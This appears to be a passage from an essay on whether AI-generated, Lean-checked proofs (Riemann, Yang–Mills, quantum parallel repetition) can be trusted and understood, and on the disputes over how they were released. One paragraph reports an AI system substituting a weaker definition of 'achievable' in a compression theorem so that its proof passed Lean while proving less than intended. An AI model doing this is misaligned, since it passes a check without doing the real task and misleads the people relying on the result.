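### Belief as a social process

The computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made a stronger claim in their 1979 paper *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading its proof, criticising it, generalising it and using it in their own work. Because nobody would do this with a computer's long, dull proof that a program worked, they thought such a proof could never earn the same confidence. They cited an estimate by the mathematician Stanisław Ulam that mathematicians published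 200,000 theorems a year, most of which other people ignored.

This is a good description of how mathematicians came to accept the proofs by Wiles and Perelman. But a social process can go wrong, as it did when mathematicians kept using the classification of finite simple groups while its proof was missing a whole case.

In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) apply the old argument to the October release, which they call industrial pollution. They argue that a machine-made proof that people can't read "fails to function as a proof at all". They object that nobody can be sure the definitions are right, that the checking software needs checking too, and that an unreadable proof is useless even if it is correct.

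### Checking the definitions

Their example of a bad definition comes from Leonhard Euler, who claimed in the eighteenth century that every solid with flat faces satisfies

V − E + F = 2

where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside has twice as many of each, which gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Euler had simply not been thinking of hollow solids, and mathematicians took another hundred years to say exactly which solids the formula covers. An AI system that writes its own definitions can likewise prove something other than what people wanted.

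*Aligning Information Theory and Formal Verification* (2026) describes a case of this in a basic theorem about data compression. The theorem gives the limit on how far you can compress data if you accept a given amount of distortion. For the case exactly at that limit, the AI system used a weaker definition of "achievable" than in the rest of the theorem. Lean accepted the proof, but people noticed the difference.

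Better software can't remove the need for this kind of reading. As *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) points out, a computer can't check that a formal statement matches an informal question until someone writes the question formally. Somebody would then have to check that new version against the original question. However many versions you add, a person eventually has to judge whether one of them means what people intended.

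DeMillo and Lipton are right that Lean can't check its own definitions. But they also predict that the definitions for truly interesting theorems will never get "a clean bill of health". The Riemann hypothesis is a counterexample, because experts had agreed on its formal statement before there was a proof. DeMillo and Lipton's objection is much stronger for Yang–Mills theory, where experts disagree about what would count as proving that the theory exists.

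### Checking the checker

DeMillo and Lipton also argue that Lean only moves trust from the proof to the software. A reader has to trust the language model, the translation into Lean, the compiler, the operating system and the kernel. They cite a 1984 lecture in which the programmer Ken Thompson showed that a compiler could insert a flaw into the programs it builds, even if their source code looks clean.

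The language model doesn't belong on this list, because Lean's kernel applies the same rules to every proof, whoever wrote it. DeMillo and Lipton also treat OpenAI's withdrawal of some October manuscripts as a sign that the whole process is fragile. But according to *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi, 2026), all three withdrawn manuscripts came from the group without Lean proofs, so the withdrawals, if anything, count in Lean's favour.

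Their concern about the kernel is better supported, because it accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July. They worry most that a false statement could enter a shared library unnoticed, and people could then use it to "prove" anything.

This worry mostly doesn't apply to the Riemann proof, because several separately written kernels accepted it. Hardly anyone has checked the October results as thoroughly. Still, once developers fix a bug in a kernel, people can recheck old proofs in hours or days, whereas nobody could referee the whole mathematical literature again if referees turned out to have been missing a certain kind of mistake.

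### What people can do with an unexplained theorem

DeMillo and Lipton say that even if the definitions and the software are both correct, machine checking conveys only a single bit of information, verified or not verified. They consider the manuscript's usefulness "effectively zero" if a graduate student can't learn a new way of thinking from it.

Sometimes a single bit is useful, though. In 1976 Gary Miller devised a quick way to test whether a number is prime. It builds on the fact that a prime number n always divides

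a^(n−1) − 1

for any whole number a that isn't a multiple of n. For example, 2^14 − 1 is 16,383, which 15 doesn't divide, so 15 can't be prime. Some numbers that aren't prime also pass for certain values of a. Miller used a stricter version of the test and showed that, if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true, you never have to try many values. Eric Bach later worked out that it is enough to go up to

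2(ln n)²

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a number with 100 digits, that is at most about 106,000 values, whereas looking for a factor by trial division could take up to 10^50 attempts.

Miller's result therefore became unconditional as soon as people could trust Alpöge's proof, and nobody had to understand theta lifts first. The practical gain was small, because since 2002 programmers have had a slower test that needs no unproved hypothesis, and most programs use a randomized version of Miller's test with a negligible chance of error. DeMillo and Lipton add, correctly, that a conditional theorem stays valid even if its condition is false. But if the hypothesis had been false, Miller's theorem would have shown nothing about his test.

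People hoped to get much more than this from a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Lean code alone doesn't provide it. *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?* (2026) summarises the usual complaint, which is that Lean scripts "do not convey any purpose". A reader can see that each step is valid but not why it is there.

The computer scientist Henry Yuen had this experience with a proof that OpenAI released in August, on a problem he had worked on himself. The problem concerns two players who can't talk to each other but share entangled particles. If they win a certain game 90 per cent of the time and play it 100 separate times, their chance of winning every game is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. Playing all 100 games at once might let them coordinate their answers across the games and do better. OpenAI's theorem is that their chance of winning every game must still fall exponentially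 as the number of games grows.

Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, complains that the manuscript spends a long time on routine preparation and then introduces its main idea in the fourth section "without any fuss or fanfare". He adds that the Lean proof gave him no understanding. But he did find the idea, a particular way of lining up the players' quantum states. The manuscript was useful to him because he already knew what to look for, while a graduate student might have missed the idea.

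### The quarrel over the Riemann release

Brian Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof without fully understanding it. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal said Alpöge should have written an understandable account before announcing anything, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

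Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, defended the release on his blog three days later, writing, "Now the work on RH can begin." He does not admire unexplained proofs, and tells his students that mathematics is "not a race to be the first to prove something by button pressing". But he borrowed Daniel Litt's image of a library that holds every possible book. In Calegari's account, Alpöge had found the book containing the proof and taken it off the shelf, and had not claimed to have written it in the traditional sense.

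Alpöge released only the code because, he said, he didn't want a "slop writeup" attached to this problem and assumed he couldn't produce a readable one, as Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports. He has since promised to write the argument out properly.

Calegari has the better argument about timing. Michael Rubinstein posted his first explanation the day after the release, and other people soon began their own. None of them could have started if Alpöge had kept the code until he mastered it, and nobody knows how long that would have taken.

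Conrad's objection is stronger if you consider who gets credit. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reports that he was the thesis adviser of Alessandro Masullo, who wrote the rival 940-page draft. Masullo had worked on it for almost 12 years. He had avoided AI partly because he feared that a model might use his ideas without crediting him, and he released the draft early because of Alpöge's announcement. Conrad is hardly a neutral judge, but if whoever releases code first gets the credit, mathematicians who want to explain their work before announcing it will keep losing to people who don't.

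### Who will do the explaining?

In August, AI companies did some of the explaining themselves. When Claude proved that at least 67.2 per cent of the zeros of the zeta function obey the Riemann hypothesis, up from 41.6 per cent, two mathematicians at Anthropic checked the proof and wrote a short account for experts. OpenAI announced ten results around the same time. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by Zvi, quotes the company as saying that people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and that each solution came with a Lean certificate and the model's account of its thinking.

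By October OpenAI had given a model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each, and the solutions took about three hours of computing on average. Lei and Ren needed about two months to rewrite one proof. At that rate, the 372 problems in the October release would take about 124 person-years. Most of the proofs are probably easier than the Navier–Stokes one, but the people who could explain them have their own research to do.

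They may also get little credit for it. Tao thinks mathematicians have long rewarded solving problems too much and explaining the solutions too little. DeMillo and Lipton disagree, and point out that mathematicians greatly admired Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős's new proof of the prime number theorem, which came half a century after the first. But Selberg and Erdős had a new method. Lei and Ren claimed no original contribution, and a young mathematician looking for a job might hesitate to do the same.

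Original research has become a riskier choice too. A post on the blog aggregator Planet Musings describes the fear that somebody could take up your problem on a whim and get too far ahead for you to ever catch up. This might push more people towards explaining results, or out of mathematics.

### The proof that a committee kept

OpenAI tried another arrangement with its Yang–Mills proof, which it announced on 26 October. Its model had written the proof by 9 September, and OpenAI finished the Lean version on 16 October. The company gave both to five physicists instead of publishing them. Троицкий вариант — Наука's *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (2026) names them as Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov, Nikita Nekrasov and the group's leader, the Nobel laureate David Gross. Jaffe had helped write the official description of the prize problem. The physicists said they wanted to be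 convinced that the 1,147-page proof was correct before they released it.

Three days after the announcement, leading mathematicians met at the Royal Society in London to discuss the future of their subject. According to Hindustan Times, many were excited by what AI could do but critical of the companies' behavior. They complained of almost impenetrable papers and of secrecy, which they said could create an illusion of progress. Kevin Buzzard told the meeting that the companies were doing only one part of the job. *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026) notes that a group of mathematicians that advises OpenAI on how to release its results also called for the Yang–Mills material to be released immediately.

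On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied and published about a million lines of Lean code. Its members had checked that the code matched the problem, but they withheld the written proof, which they said they "do not claim to fully understand". Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes the physicist Edward Witten, Jaffe's co-author on the official description, who called the result a "very important milestone". The result builds on a difficult programme that Tadeusz Balaban began in the 1980s. Witten thinks that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s".

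Keeping the manuscript secret achieved little once the code was out. Within hours, other groups were using AI agents to turn the code into their own explanations, as Peter Woit reported in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*. About a month after the original announcement, the committee gave in to the criticism and released the manuscript too. Its members said they had not expected or asked for the proof, and had felt responsible for checking it before passing it on.

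That would have been a good reason for delay if OpenAI had not already announced what it had proved. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit objects that for a month nobody outside the committee could challenge the claim, and he thinks it needed challenging. OpenAI had described part of the work as a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the main theory of particle physics, but Woit says the manuscript's version has no Higgs field, which the real theory needs to give particles mass. He is a harsh critic who dismisses the whole document as "slop", and others may find more in it now that they can read it.

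DeMillo and Lipton suggest a simpler arrangement, in which a company chooses one theorem, submits an abstract to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society (which accepts nearly all reasonable ones), and sends somebody who can explain the proof and answer questions. This is much like Tao's test of whether anyone understands a proof. It would also make the company spend its own people's time before asking for anyone else's. Buckmaster could probably have given such a talk about his Navier–Stokes paper in November. Alpöge could have explained his strategy for the Riemann hypothesis, but he might have struggled with questions about the parts Claude worked out.
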